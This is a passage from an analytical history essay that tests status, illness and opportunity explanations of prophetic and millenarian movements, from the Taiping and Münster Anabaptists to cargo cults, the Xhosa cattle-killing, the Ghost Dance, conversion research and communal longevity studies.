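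The main rival explanation is mental illness. In 1954 the psychiatrist P. M. Yap judged that Hong probably suffered from "hysteria", perhaps with a paranoid element. Kilcourse objects that the evidence is inadequate and that nobody has access to Hong's state of mind. Illness may well explain why Hong had visions, but not why he waited six years before acting on them or why the congregation in Guangxi believed him.

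Political opportunity explains a good deal about the later rebellion, but nothing about 1837 or 1843, when Hong was a village schoolmaster. Weller (1994), in *Resistance, Chaos and Control in China*, points out that other uprisings in Guangxi had shown how weak the state was. A local degree-holder also accused Hong's followers of plotting rebellion before there is any evidence that they were.

The status explanation is strongest in accounting for the content of Hong's visions and for their timing, since both turning points followed a failure. It is also compatible with sincerity, because humiliation may have shaped a story that Hong then fully believed.

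The most telling details come from Hamberg's account, published in 1854, when Hong already ruled in Nanjing. Smith (1976) records that Hamberg hoped the proceeds would pay for Hong Rengan's journey there, so both men had reason to make the sick student sound like a future king. The account also depends on memory, and Hamberg suspected that Hong had confused the stranger who told his fortune in Canton with the men who gave him the tracts the next day.

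### Jan of Leiden

Jan of Leiden (1509–36) rose much faster. He had been a tailor, a merchant and an innkeeper before he joined the Anabaptists, Protestants who baptised adults. He followed the prophet Jan Matthys, a baker from Haarlem. Early in 1534 the Anabaptists took control of Münster, in north-west Germany, and the bishop who ruled the city besieged it. Matthys died fighting outside the walls on 5 April. Jan, who was twenty-five, took over as leader and later married Matthys's widow. In September, soon after the defenders beat off a major assault, he became king of the "New Jerusalem".

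By most accounts Jan took sixteen wives. One of them, Elisabeth Wandscherer, told him during the famine of 1535 that God could not want the people to starve while the court lived in luxury. She gave back her jewellery and asked to leave the city, and he had her beheaded. The city fell less than two weeks later, and the following January the bishop's executioners tortured Jan to death.

Jan clearly gained rank, but that does not explain why he became an Anabaptist. Imperial law had punished adult baptism with death since 1529, so an ambitious tailor had safer choices. He could not have foreseen the siege or Matthys's death. Political opportunity explains his rise better than anything known about his earlier life. The besieged city needed a commander, Matthys's death had left the prophet's place empty, and each failed assault gave Jan the kind of proof that Weber thought a charismatic leader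 needs. Ambition may still explain why Jan took the opportunity and other men did not. Madness is a less convincing explanation, since he kept control of a starving city for more than a year.

It is hard to judge whether Jan van Leiden, the king of Münster, was sincere. Women greatly outnumbered men in the city, which gave the leaders a practical reason to allow polygamy, and the Old Testament gave them precedents. Neither required him to take sixteen wives, but he could have enjoyed his position and still believed that God had made him king.

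The lieutenants who agreed to serve under Jan, a former tailor, are evidence against the idea that frustrated people become leaders. Bernhard Knipperdolling, who became mayor under the Anabaptists and later Jan's deputy, was a rich cloth merchant from a patrician family. Heinrich Krechting, the chancellor, had been a mayor and a judge elsewhere.

Most of the story comes from Jan's enemies. Hermann von Kerssenbrock, who had been a schoolboy in Münster, wrote his hostile history decades later. Heinrich Gresbeck, a carpenter who lived through the siege, escaped and helped the besiegers get in, so he had good reason to distance himself from the king. Opponents of the Anabaptists often used Wandscherer's execution as propaganda. These accounts are more reliable about Jan's actions than about his motives.

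### Joanna Southcott

Joanna Southcott (1750–1814) was the daughter of a small farmer in Devon. She worked in a dairy and a shop, and then for many years as a domestic servant in Exeter. One employer dismissed her after a footman, whose advances she had refused, said she was "growing mad". In 1792, aged forty-two, she began writing down prophecies that she believed came from God. She came to see herself as the woman "clothed with the sun" in the Book of Revelation. After she began publishing in 1801, she won thousands of followers, including several clergymen.

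No church would have given Southcott comparable authority. The Church of England did not ordain women, and in 1803 the Methodists, whose meetings she had attended, ruled that women should not generally preach. But a prophet did not need a church's permission. Because Southcott said that her words were God's, she could tell bishops what they ought to do, even though she was a former servant.

The status explanation fits what she gained but not how she acted. She waited nine years to publish, then paid for it with her own savings. She kept asking the clergy to examine her writings, and she sealed predictions so that others could compare them with events. An impostor would have had good reason to avoid such tests. But someone who wanted respect might have wanted the clergy's approval above all, so this evidence is not decisive.

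Her last prophecy is stronger evidence. In 1814, at sixty-four, she announced that she was pregnant with Shiloh, a new messiah, and let doctors examine her. She was by then the secure leader of a movement, and she risked that position on a prediction that would be tested within months. This looks much more like sincere belief than a plan to keep her rank. She died that December of an illness that had made her look pregnant. The illness explains her final claim but not the twenty-two years of prophecy before it. The charge of madness from her years as a servant came from a man with a grudge.

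War with France and high food prices may explain why so many people were ready to listen to Southcott in the 1790s and 1800s, but not why she, of all the servants in England, began to prophesy. She left far more in her own words than Jan did, though much of it describes her earlier life as she saw it after becoming a prophet.

### Inferring a motive from a life

Far more people suffer such frustrations than become prophets. According to Hamberg, about 500 candidates sat the examinations in Hong's district each time, and a district received between eight and twenty-four degrees, so at least nineteen out of twenty failed. Failing an examination therefore explains almost nothing about why an educated Chinese man became a prophet, because nearly everyone he studied with had failed too. The China Project's *The time Jesus's younger brother led a revolution in China* (2020) similarly argues that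 Hong was unusual in how he connected three experiences that were not themselves unusual: failing, having a vivid dream and coming across Christianity.

Failure may still have played a part, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. As with ordinary members, only a comparison with similar people could settle this, and it would have to include prophets whom nobody followed. Historical records mostly cover prophets who found followers, so something that helps a prophet succeed, such as a friend as capable as Feng Yunshan, can look like a reason people become prophets.

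Biographers also look for causes already knowing that their subject founded a movement. Almost every life contains a humiliation, so they can find one and call it the cause. Shoko Asahara, the founder of Aum Shinrikyo, failed to get into university, but so did many other young Japanese. If Hong had passed his examinations and then had visions, someone could have blamed the visions on disappointment with a minor post. The timing of Hong's visions and his words to his parents are better evidence than his failure alone, because they connect the failure to what he did next. Nothing so specific connects an earlier disappointment to Jan's or Southcott's prophecies.

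### Rivals and lieutenants

A charismatic leader cannot settle a dispute with a rival prophet by appealing to rules. Both claim a gift from heaven and only one can be right, so in Weber's account they have to settle it through some kind of contest. Rivals might therefore try to outdo each other with more extreme or more exact predictions.

The Taiping case gives some support to the first half of this idea. By 1849 so many members of the Guangxi congregation were going into trances and speaking for God that the movement was close to breaking up. They asked Hong to decide which voices were genuine. He recognised only two, both belonging to poor men with little education. Yang Xiuqing spoke for God and Xiao Chaogui for Jesus. Weller finds this surprising, because spirit possession had played no part in Hong's own teaching. The choice also mattered because Yang and Xiao were pushing the movement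 towards rebellion, and Hong accepted their interpretation along with their voices. In 1853 Yang, still speaking as God, told Hong to treat his female officials more leniently. Three years later Hong decided that Yang was plotting to take the throne and had him killed, along with his family and known associates.

The Anabaptists also became more militant when one prophet replaced another. Melchior Hoffman, who had spread the movement in the Netherlands, opposed violence. After the authorities in Strasbourg imprisoned him, Matthys became leader and preached armed resistance. Persecution may explain the change just as well as rivalry does.

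Competition more often destroys a movement than radicalises it. Weller describes a group of Apostolics in Yucatán who expected the Second Coming in 1970. Several members in trances issued contradictory commands about ritual and accused each other of speaking for Satan, and the group collapsed. The leaders of the Shakers, a celibate American sect, avoided collapse during a wave of rival revelations by endorsing one in which the sect's dead founder promised spiritual gifts only to members in union with the leadership.

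There is less evidence that rivalry makes predictions more precise. The trance mediums in these cases fought over ritual, diet and leadership, not dates. After Southcott's death, the shoemaker John Ward claimed to be her successor, and a century later Mabel Barltrop, a clergyman's widow, believed that she was Shiloh. Their claims raised their rank without setting a date for the end. The Millerites come closer to the pattern, because a lesser preacher, Samuel Snow, popularised the exact date of 22 October 1844, and Miller accepted it only about two weeks beforehand. But Snow calculated the date from the Jewish calendar, and he may have promoted it only because he believed his calculation was correct.

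## Do such movements restore the dignity of a humiliated people?

Conquest lowers the standing of a whole people. A chief who loses his court to a foreign magistrate may have little in common with a labourer on a foreigner's farm, but the newcomers look down on both, and neither can change that by getting richer. A prophet who promises that the entire nation will rise offers them a standing that individual success cannot.

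Many anthropologists have explained the prophetic movements of colonised peoples as attempts to restore their dignity. Their account concerns the status of the group, and the complaint resembles what psychologists call collective narcissism, the belief that one's group is exceptional and denied its due, though a conquered people has better grounds for complaint than most groups. But besides humiliation, conquest usually brings epidemics, hunger and the loss of land, any of which could make people desperate enough to follow a prophet.

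### Wallace's model of revitalization

The American anthropologist Anthony Wallace grouped these movements with many others as *revitalization movements*, meaning deliberate, organised efforts by members of a society to create a more satisfying culture. Wallace's *Nativism and Revivalism* describes the stages of a successful movement.

A society starts in a steady state, in which no large group wants radical change. Then famine, conquest, an economic slump or pressure to adopt foreign ways puts more and more people under stress. They notice a growing gap between their own lives and the lives they could have, which others may already be living. When the accepted remedies fail, people try others, and heavy drinking, corruption and mob violence become customary. Wallace calls this period cultural distortion.

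The movement begins when a prophet, often after a vision, draws up a code that describes what is wrong, what a better society would look like and how to get there. He preaches it and promises salvation to those who accept. Disciples join him, then a mass following, and they divide the work. People with an interest in the old order resist, so the leaders have to defeat them, convert them or soften the code to calm their fears. Once most people, or at least those in control, accept the code, they remake the society's institutions. The organisation then stops running everything and becomes a church or a political party. The society reaches a new steady state, which is almost certainly different from the old one even if the prophet promised to bring back the past. In a 1956 article quoted in FoAM's *Revitalization Movements*, Wallace suggested that all organised religions may be relics of this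 process.

Wallace accepted the idea of relative deprivation, but he counted respect among the things people can be deprived of. He wrote that the good life they feel they are missing generally includes self-respect and the respect of people who matter to them, as well as comfort. Humiliation is only one of many possible stresses in his model, and the model gives no way to tell which stress mattered in a given case. The model is also hard to refute, because a movement that stops halfway counts as one that soldiers suppressed or followers deserted before it could finish.

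### Cargo, power and respect

Melanesia, the chain of islands from New Guinea to Fiji, gave anthropologists most of their examples. In the local pidgin languages, *kago*, or cargo, meant supplies and goods. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Cargo Cults* cites reports of as many as 200 movements between 1860 and 1970 whose members expected abundant cargo and the restoration of their ancestors' power. Typically a prophet told villagers that the ancestors would send the cargo if they lived in harmony and performed new rituals. Around Vailala in Papua, for example, people expected the dead to return on ghostly steamships. They destroyed their old ritual objects, drilled like soldiers and acted out Australian tea parties at tables decorated with flowers.

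Some early observers took the desire for goods literally. In 1948 the anthropologist Lucy Mair attributed the movements to "hopeless envy" of Europeans and their higher standard of living. *Cargo cults* (Lindstrom 2018) describes how later writers came to think the cargo stood for something else.

Peter Worsley, who surveyed some sixty of these movements in *The Trumpet Shall Sound* (1957), thought it stood for power. Melanesians lived in small groups that were often hostile to one another, and each clan had its own spirits, so a man who spoke for his clan's spirits had no authority over other clans. But a prophet whose message came from a higher supernatural source could address all the clans and unite people who had never cooperated. Worsley saw this as an early form of resistance to colonial rule that would later give way to ordinary politics.

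Kenelm Burridge put more weight on Europeans' failure to treat Melanesians as equals. In the 1950s he worked near Bogia, on the north coast of New Guinea, where villagers still remembered a prophet named Mambu. Mambu was a Catholic convert who had worked on a plantation. In the 1930s he told his followers that ancestors inside a volcano were preparing goods for them, and that they would no longer have to pay the colonial head tax. They put on European clothes and built sheds near the cemeteries to hold the goods. Burridge observed that Australians mostly treated Papua New Guineans as animals or children. Money had also become a new measure of a person's worth, and villagers found it hard to get. He concluded that they wanted above all to become "new men", whom Europeans would have to recognise as their moral equals, and that axes and tinned food mattered largely as proof of that equality.

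Both accounts can explain why Mambu's followers wanted to stop paying the tax, since it took their money and marked them as subjects. But self-government should have been enough to satisfy people if Worsley was right, while Burridge's account implies that their main grievance would have remained if the administration had handed over power but still treated them with contempt. Few new movements of the classic kind arose after most of the colonies became independent in the 1970s, but this decline fits either view because independence brought both self-government and formal equality.

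Lindstrom also reports the anthropologist L. Sackett's proposal that such movements broke out between the remote villages and the colonial centres, where officials interfered but brought few benefits, especially if local leaders were too weak to stop a prophet. On this account, remote villages had little to do with the government and so little reason to resent it, while villages close to the centres had access to European goods and knowledge. People in between suffered both indignity and a lack of goods, so it is hard to say which one moved them.

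### The Paliau movement

The movement that Paliau Maloat led in the Admiralty Islands, north of New Guinea, shows that the pursuit of dignity can be separate from the expectation of cargo. Paliau came home from conscript service with the Japanese military at the end of the Second World War. He proposed a "New Way", under which different communities would share their gardens and fishing grounds and work together to advance economically. His followers gave up many of their old rites, rearranged their settlements and adopted new rules for family life and government. According to Wallace, they wanted more control over their own affairs than the Japanese or the Australians had allowed them, but they did not aim to drive out all whites.

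Some of the younger followers then said they were in contact with Jesus, and that he was about to return with the ancestral dead. They expected planes and ships loaded with bulldozers, sheet metal, money and tinned food. While they waited, they destroyed property and danced ecstatically.

Lindstrom's survey includes the whole movement among the famous cargo cults. Wallace denied that the movement was a cargo cult, and treated the younger followers' expectations as a brief cargo cult that interrupted it. Wallace's reading fits the order of events better. Paliau offered people a way to regain control of their lives before the visions began, and his programme outlasted them. Voters elected him to Papua New Guinea's parliament in 1968, before independence, and to the provincial council in 1979. His movement became a political bloc and a church, much as Wallace's model predicts.

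Wallace, drawing on the anthropologist Margaret Mead, credited the movement with helping to create self-respecting, self-governing communities. If so, it restored some dignity through cooperation and elections rather than the arrival of the dead. The war may explain the visions better than humiliation does, because the islanders had recently seen foreign armies bring in enormous quantities of goods by ship and plane.

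### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In southern Africa, a similar prophecy ended in mass starvation. The Xhosa, who lived in what is now the Eastern Cape, had resisted colonial expansion for nearly eighty years. In their most recent war against the British, from 1850 to 1853, imperial troops had burned their crops and captured their cattle. A new governor, Sir George Grey, then began appointing magistrates to take over the chiefs' powers. Meanwhile lungsickness, an incurable disease that had arrived on a Dutch ship, killed as many as 100,000 Xhosa cattle.

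In April 1856 a teenage girl named Nongqawuse said spirits had told her that if the Xhosa killed their cattle, destroyed their corn and stopped planting, the dead would rise and bring new herds free of disease. King Sarhili supported her, and most of his people obeyed. *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) gives estimates of 400,000 cattle slaughtered and 40,000 deaths from starvation. At least another 40,000 people left home in search of food, many to work for white farmers. The colonial government gave almost all the remaining Xhosa land to white settlers and its own black clients.

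Some Xhosa refused to take part in the cattle-killing, and Peires (1986), in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, used their refusal to test rival explanations for the movement. He estimated that at least 85 per cent of the men in the seven most affected chiefdoms took part. The estimate is rough because he based it on how many men had left by the end of 1857 and assumed that most of those still at home were unbelievers.

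Belief in the prophecies followed cattle disease most closely. The first prophecies came from the districts that the disease reached first. Chief Phatho had been a faithful ally of the colony and lost no land in the war, so he had less reason than most to feel humiliated by it, but he became a firm believer after lungsickness killed 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle. Chief Feni held out even after the dead failed to rise in February 1857, but began killing his cattle two months later, when the disease broke out among them. Lungsickness barely touched Chief Anta's herds, and his was the only chiefdom that refused entirely. He had lost his ancestral land and had shot one of his own brothers to stop him surrendering to the British, so he should have been among the first to believe if defeat and dispossession were enough.

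Land loss alone is a poor explanation for who joined. Three leading believers, Sarhili, Phatho and Mhala, had lost no land in the recent war, while the chiefdoms that had lost the most were slow to join.

Disease alone doesn't explain the cattle-killing either. The Mfengu, African allies of the colony, lost 90 per cent or more of their cattle in places, yet nearly all of them refused to slaughter the rest. Peires lists eleven named rulers, plus the Mfengu chiefs as a group. All five of the strong believers had lost many cattle to disease, and none had gained land from the frontier wars. Four others on the list also had heavy losses but firmly refused to kill their cattle. Three of these had gained land, and the fourth was a Christian chief. This suggests that disease led people to kill their cattle mainly where colonial rule had done nothing for them. That gives some support to the idea that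 such movements appeal to a humiliated people, but a dozen cases can't settle it, and people who had gained land also had more to lose by obeying the prophecy.

In an interview for eNCA's *Colonial narratives*, the historian JJ Klaas argues that the Xhosa killed their cattle to halt the disease. This explains the slaughter but not why they also destroyed their corn. Peires thinks they saw sickness in cattle as a sign that people had angered the spirits by witchcraft or other wrongdoing, so everything they had raised was tainted and had to be destroyed. They believed defeat in war polluted people too, and Peires suspects it added to their sense of impurity, though he admits he has no hard evidence. If he is right, humiliation may have made the prophecy more convincing without starting the killing.

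The prophecy also affected people's standing among other Xhosa. Believers called themselves "soft", a term of praise for someone who puts the community before himself, and called those who refused "hard", meaning stingy or disloyal. Many of the leading unbelievers were rich councillors who had begun to sell the meat and corn that custom required them to share. A man who kept his cattle therefore risked his good name, and sometimes his life, since some Xhosa slaughtered only because their relatives threatened them with spears. Women supported the movement overwhelmingly. Several left husbands or sons who kept planting, and Peires thinks women hoped to escape exhausting labour and, if widowed, to regain their lost position. Their complaint was partly about their place in Xhosa society, so the departure of the British would not have ended it.

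### The Ghost Dance

On 1 January 1889, during a solar eclipse, a Northern Paiute woodcutter in Nevada named Wovoka fell into a trance. He said afterwards that he had died and gone to heaven, where he saw the dead young again and dancing. He said God gave him five songs for controlling the weather and told him that his people must not lie, steal or fight whites, and should work for whites. Hittman (1992) compiled this account from early interviews in *The 1890 Ghost Dance in Nevada*.

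Wovoka also said that God had made him "President of the West", sharing the presidency with Benjamin Harrison. The title made a Paiute labourer the equal of the head of the nation that had taken his people's land, and it is the clearest sign in his teaching of a wish for status. But he first became famous for bringing rain during a severe drought in Nevada, which threatened the farm jobs with white employers that local Paiutes depended on. James Josephus, a Paiute police captain from a nearby reservation, asked Wovoka for help. Wovoka promised rain within three days. It came, and Josephus became a believer.

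The message grew more violent as it spread east to the Great Plains. According to Wallace, people there expected fire and flood to destroy the whites and any Indians who had adopted their ways, and to return America to the dancers and their dead. The Lakota also hoped that the bison would come back. Ostler (1999), in *They Regard Their Passing As Wakan*, points out that the herds had given the Plains peoples food, clothing and shelter and were vital to their culture. Either hunger or humiliation would therefore have given the Lakota reason to want the bison back.

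The dancers planned no violence, but many Lakota believed that their "ghost shirts" would stop bullets, and settlers feared an uprising. *The Ghost Dance* recounts how Indian police killed the Lakota leader Sitting Bull in a scuffle on 15 December 1890. Two weeks later, federal troops massacred a band of about two hundred dancers at Wounded Knee in South Dakota.

The sociologist Russell Thornton asked why some peoples joined the Ghost Dances and others did not. He thought the dancers were trying to save their nations from dying out by bringing back the dead to restore their numbers. If so, small peoples and those that had recently shrunk should have been the most likely to join. He first tested this on the 1890 dance. *Demographic Antecedents of Tribal Participation in the 1870 Ghost Dance Movement* (Thornton 1982) repeats the test on the earlier dance, which also began in western Nevada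 but spread mainly to California and Oregon. It lists 103 peoples who had known about the dance and counts as participants any that performed it at least once.

| Peoples who knew of the 1870 dance | Danced | Did not | Share that danced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 members or fewer | 50 | 4 | 93% |
| More than 200 members | 32 | 17 | 65% |
| Lost at least half their number since the 1850s | 33 | 8 | 80% |
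| Lost less than half since the 1850s | 12 | 11 | 52% |
| Lost at least 80% since first European contact | 30 | 11 | 73% |
| Lost less than 80% since first contact | 23 | 8 | 74% |

Thornton measured each relationship with a coefficient, Q, that runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no association. Q is the difference between two products divided by their sum. For recent decline, the first product is the 33 peoples that had shrunk and danced times the 11 that had done neither, or 363. The second is the two remaining counts, 12 and 8, multiplied together, or 96. Q is therefore 267/459, or about 0.58. For the 1890 dance it was 0.63.

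Dancing was therefore associated with recent losses but not with losses since first contact. Among the larger peoples, those with the heaviest long-term losses were less likely to dance. Thornton had found the same unexpected pattern in the 1890 data, and suggested that a people that was still fairly large after generations of loss might feel confident of surviving. He checked this by comparing when peoples first met Europeans. Among the larger peoples, 23 of the 28 that first met Europeans in 1800 or later danced, compared with 9 of the 20 that had met them earlier.

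These results don't fit a simple theory of humiliation well. The peoples whom Europeans reached first had usually suffered their contempt the longest, but they danced less. A recent threat to a people's survival explains the results better. However, Thornton did not measure humiliation, and peoples that had just lost half their members had often lost land and independence in the same years. Hittman (1973), in *The 1870 Ghost Dance at the Walker River Reservation*, attributed the earlier dance, in the place where it began, partly to the loss of land.

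Thornton's data also have problems. He had figures on recent decline for only 64 of the 103 peoples, and he estimated many of those figures himself. He entered the Northern Paiutes as seven separate groups, all of which took up the dance. Five of the seven had 200 members or fewer, so one people added five cases to the apparent link between small size and dancing. Dobyns (1986), reviewing Thornton's book *We Shall Live Again*, found a similar inconsistency in the data for 1890. Thornton had counted both Acoma, a single village, and Keres, a language spoken in Acoma and several other villages. But when Dobyns counted every village separately, the number of cases rose from 73 to 91 and Thornton's clearest correlation grew stronger.

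### A colonial label

Thornton wrote in *We Shall Live Again* (1986) that the Ghost Dances were deliberate responses to a threat rather than mass hysteria. He made the point because observers had often described the movements of colonised peoples as madness. Officials called one such movement the "Vailala Madness". Bradford and Qotole note in *A great debate* that colonial historians called the Xhosa movement the "Cattle-Killing Delusion" and claimed that its purpose was war. In 1888 the Xhosa writer W. W. Gqoba, who had lived through the movement, attacked the story of a war plot.

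The term "cargo cult" has a similar history. Lindstrom traces its first appearance in print to a November 1945 issue of a colonial news magazine, in which a resident named Norris Mervyn Bird warned of unrest in New Guinea. Bird blamed missionaries for teaching equality, which he thought gave people a "sense of injustice". He knew that believers had a grievance but treated it as a symptom, describing them as "infected" with a disorder.

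Later critics have argued that the label "cargo cult" makes political demands look irrational. Observers applied it to Maasina Rule, a movement on the island of Malaita that the anthropologist Roger Keesing considered nationalist, with only minor religious elements. Some writers have applied it to the movements against Indonesian rule in West Papua, and Lindstrom warns that this can make them seem less serious and legitimate. Other critics think the category lumps together movements with little in common. If they are right, a list of 200 cargo cults is not 200 pieces of evidence for any one theory, including the theory that such movements seek dignity.

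Defenders of the dignity theory can reply that it doesn't depend on the label, because the participants themselves spoke of their standing. Even Bird reported them saying that their ancestors had sent the cargo and white men had intercepted the ships. That story attributes European wealth to theft rather than superiority. On the island of Tanna, followers of a figure called John Frum expected black and white people to change places.

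Most such statements reach us through officials, missionaries and anthropologists. *A Text in Its Context* cautions that the government anthropologist F. E. Williams, the main source on Vailala, selected what he recorded. But Bird did not want to make the believers sound reasonable, so he is unlikely to have invented their grievance out of sympathy.

People can also defend a prophecy for the sake of their dignity without believing it. During the cattle-killing, Chief Mhala's principal son, Makinana, asked a British magistrate why the English took the Xhosa for fools. He granted that the English were very skilled at manufacturing, but asked whether the Xhosa might know more about other things. Makinana stood by his father throughout the movement, although he privately doubted that the dead would rise.

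## How do sacrifice and belonging keep people believing?

Makinana stood by a movement whose central promise he doubted. Other people, including some members of Creative Initiative, have joined a movement first and come to believe in it later. Conversion is usually pictured in the opposite order, with a person being convinced by a prophecy and then seeking out the people who preach it.

### Friends before doctrine

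The sociologists Lofland and Stark (1965) saw this happen in a small millenarian group on the American West Coast. *Becoming a World-Saver* disguises the group's name, but the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society identifies it as the early Unification Church, the movement of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. Its members expected God to restore the world to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967. A Korean missionary, called Miss Lee in the study, arrived in 1959 and won five committed converts in two years. By mid-1963 the researchers counted 21 converts. Most of them shared houses and flats, paid their wages from menial jobs into a common fund, and spent their spare time looking for recruits. The researchers took part in the group's life from early 1962 and also interviewed relatives, workmates and people who had shown some interest but never joined.

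They concluded that conversion depended on seven conditions, each of which reduced the number of people who might join. A future convert had felt acute tension for a long time, was used to thinking about problems in religious terms, and had gone looking for a new faith because the ordinary churches disappointed him. He met the group at a turning point, such as a failed examination or a move to a strange town. He then grew attached to at least one member and had no close ties outside the group to hold him back. These six conditions were enough to make him a "verbal convert", who sincerely professed the doctrine but did little about it. He became a "total convert", ready to give the group his time and money, only if he also spent his days among members who already had.

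The friendships usually formed while the doctrine still seemed doubtful or absurd, and the sociologists wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Miss Lee herself had lived in the prophet's house in Korea because she enjoyed his company, while she still "could not agree with the message intellectually". Her first American convert, Bertha, belonged to a trio of housewives in a hamlet outside a university town. The other two followed her, as did the husband of one of them and his friend from the plywood factory.

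A newly married student, by contrast, left the group. He had begun to accept the doctrine as he grew close to Miss Lee and another member, but his wife tried to believe and could not. One night, just before a prayer meeting, he rushed in and said in tears that he was leaving, though he still thought the message was probably true. He took some months to stop believing it.

These life histories also show the status motive. Elmer, the friend from the factory, had failed at two colleges and thought of himself as a young Thomas Edison. Merwin, the husband, had planned a business empire and gone bankrupt. A graduate student named Lester believed he was destined to revive the church single-handed. One member liked to say that they would be "in on the ground floor of something big". The group promised its members that they would rule the restored earth almost as gods, and that the best positions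 would go to those who joined early.

But Minnie Mae, one of the three housewives, had no such ambitions and wanted a happier marriage. Lofland and Stark thought that many Americans suffered worse frustrations than any of these people. They also thought the group offered such people few if any advantages over other unusual religions. Its members were just nearby and had time to make friends. If they were right, Elmer's ambition may have made him receptive to some flattering doctrine, and his friends determined which one he adopted.

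All 15 converts on whom the researchers had full information met the model's seven conditions, but this is weak evidence for the model because the researchers built it from the same people. The evidence about earlier tensions comes largely from converts, who tend to reinterpret their past. The evidence about friendship is better, since the researchers could watch some of the friendships form. It also agrees with what Snow and Phillips found among American Buddhists, most of whom had joined through a friend or relative. According to Breschel, Lofland later maintained that the model was only an example of how to analyse conversion to one particular movement.

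### Why demanding more can keep members

Friendship helps explain how people came to accept the doctrine, but not why the group asked so much of them. Many movements that want members make joining harder by forbidding alcohol, prescribing odd clothes or taking their members' wages. In the early 1990s the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that such demands can make a group more attractive to the people who stay.

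Iannaccone treated a congregation as a club whose members produce what they enjoy. A service is more enjoyable when the room is full and people sing loudly, so what each member gets depends on how much the others put in. A free rider who turns up occasionally and contributes little still enjoys the singing, but makes it worse for everyone else.

Suppose a church has 60 keen members who each give it eight hours a week and 40 half-hearted members who each give it one hour. The average is 5.2 hours. Each hour of that average gives a keen member satisfaction worth $10 a week and a half-hearted member satisfaction worth $2, so the keen members get $52 each and the others $10.40. The church now requires everyone to wear a costume that has no benefit in itself and is so embarrassing that wearing it is as bad as losing $20 a week. The half-hearted members leave, the average rises to eight hours,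 and each keen member gets $80 minus $20, or $60, which is $8 more than before.

Such rules can also change how the remaining members spend their time. A man who may not drink or dance, and whom outsiders find ridiculous, has fewer other ways to spend his evenings, so he gives more of them to the church. Cash dues would not have this effect, because a rich member could pay them and still take little part in services.

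Strictness helps only up to a point. If the costume cost $30 a week, the keen members would get $50 each, less than they got with the free riders. A church that turned away everyone lukewarm would also lose people who might have become keen after a year or two. Some demands endanger a group more directly, as when the Shakers forbade procreation. *The Demise of Religion* (Stausberg, Wright and Cusack, 2020) records that their last active community was down to its final few members in 2017.

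This model doesn't require the doctrine to be true or the members to believe it. A rational atheist might wear the group's required clothing because he enjoys singing with them. But strict rules also leave members surrounded by convinced people and with few friends outside the group, and Lofland and Stark's study found that people came to believe under those conditions.

A *costly commitment* is a sacrifice of money, career, time or reputation that shows loyalty to a group. It also makes leaving harder. If Ruth, the bookkeeper who expects fire to destroy the cities, has resigned from her job and given her savings to the congregation, she can't return to her old life just by changing her mind. That gives her a practical reason to avoid asking whether the prophecy is wrong.

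### Communes that lasted

Communes offer a way to test whether sacrifice holds groups together, because their members share the work and anyone can shirk. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected records of the rules and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed on their members. They were testing the theory of costly signalling, in which a sacrifice is a "hard-to-fake" sign of commitment, a phrase that *Why aren’t we all hutterites?* takes from the anthropologist William Irons. According to the theory, people who care little about the group won't bother to make the sacrifice, so members who have all made it can trust one another to do their share.

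Religious communes imposed more than twice as many demands on their members as secular communes did, including giving up alcohol, tobacco or meat, dressing alike and avoiding outsiders. Religious communes that demanded more tended to last longer, but the number of demands made no detectable difference to how long secular communes lasted.

Religious communes of that period also generally lasted much longer than secular ones. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, cite an earlier count of 143 communes from between 1776 and 1900. Sixty-three per cent of the religious communes survived for ten years, compared with 17 per cent of the secular ones.

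The result for secular communes doesn't fit Iannaccone's model well, since a ban on coffee should drive out half-hearted socialists as well as half-hearted Christians. One possible explanation comes from the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge. Members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death, so a bad harvest doesn't show that they have made a mistake. Members of a secular commune expect a better life now and can compare it with life outside. People may also accept a sacrifice more readily when they believe God requires it than when other members do. Alternatively, a commune's long life might explain its many recorded rules, because an older commune has had more time to adopt them and historians have had more records in which to find them.

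Bader and colleagues tested whether modern religious communes outlast other communes. They checked which communes in a 1995 American directory still existed in 2000, and could establish the fate of 454. Among these, 86 per cent of the religious communes had survived, compared with 78 per cent of the others. But when they allowed for other differences, such as size, age and land ownership, in the 233 cases with complete information, religion no longer had a statistically significant effect. Communes that were larger, older or owned their land were more likely to survive. Charging a fee to join and requiring members to share their income had no statistically significant effect.

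These results weaken the case for sacrifice less than they first seem to. In the adjusted figures, the odds of survival were still about one and a half times as high for religious communes, and about twice as high for those that charged a joining fee, though the sample was too small to distinguish either difference from chance. The religious communes were also about three and a half years older on average. If religion helps communes last, adjusting for age removes some of that effect. The directory left out monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a strict Christian group that holds property in common, so it missed some of the most demanding communities in the country. A joining fee is also a weaker test of devotion than a lifelong ban on meat.

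Affection may do more than any rule to keep people in a group. Bader and colleagues quote a study of communes by the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, in which the best single predictor of whether a member would leave was how often other members named him as someone they loved. Members who were named more often were less likely to leave.

Ruffle and Sosis (2007) measured cooperation directly in an experiment with members of religious and secular kibbutzim, Israeli communal settlements whose members depend on one another for their living. Two anonymous members of the same kibbutz could each take money from a shared pot, and whatever they left grew before they divided it. Religious men cooperated more than religious women or secular people of either sex, and the religious men who took part in collective rituals most often cooperated most. In Orthodox Judaism, mainly men take part in collective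 prayer, so the difference between the sexes suggests that ritual, as well as faith, affects cooperation. But Ruffle and Sosis acknowledge that more cooperative men may also choose to attend more often.

Most of these communes did not expect the world to end, and a commune can survive after its members stop believing. The studies are therefore better evidence about why people stay together and work for one another than about why they keep believing.

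### Rank and identity inside two groups

The Japanese movement Aum Shinrikyo gave its members very visible ranks. According to Wessinger's *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000), its devotees wanted to create communities of enlightened people who would survive Armageddon and establish the Buddhist kingdom of Shambala. The most committed became renunciants, who gave up their property, left their families, took new names and lived in communes. Shoko Asahara ranked them by his judgment of their spiritual progress.

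In 1994 Asahara organised the leadership into ministries like those of a government. Hideo Murai, who had studied astrophysics, headed the ministry of science and technology. Masami Tsuchiya, an organic chemist, made the nerve gas sarin. On 20 March 1995 members released it on the Tokyo subway, killing at least twelve people and injuring thousands. The attackers included Ikuo Hayashi, a heart surgeon, and Toru Toyoda, who had studied physics at the University of Tokyo.

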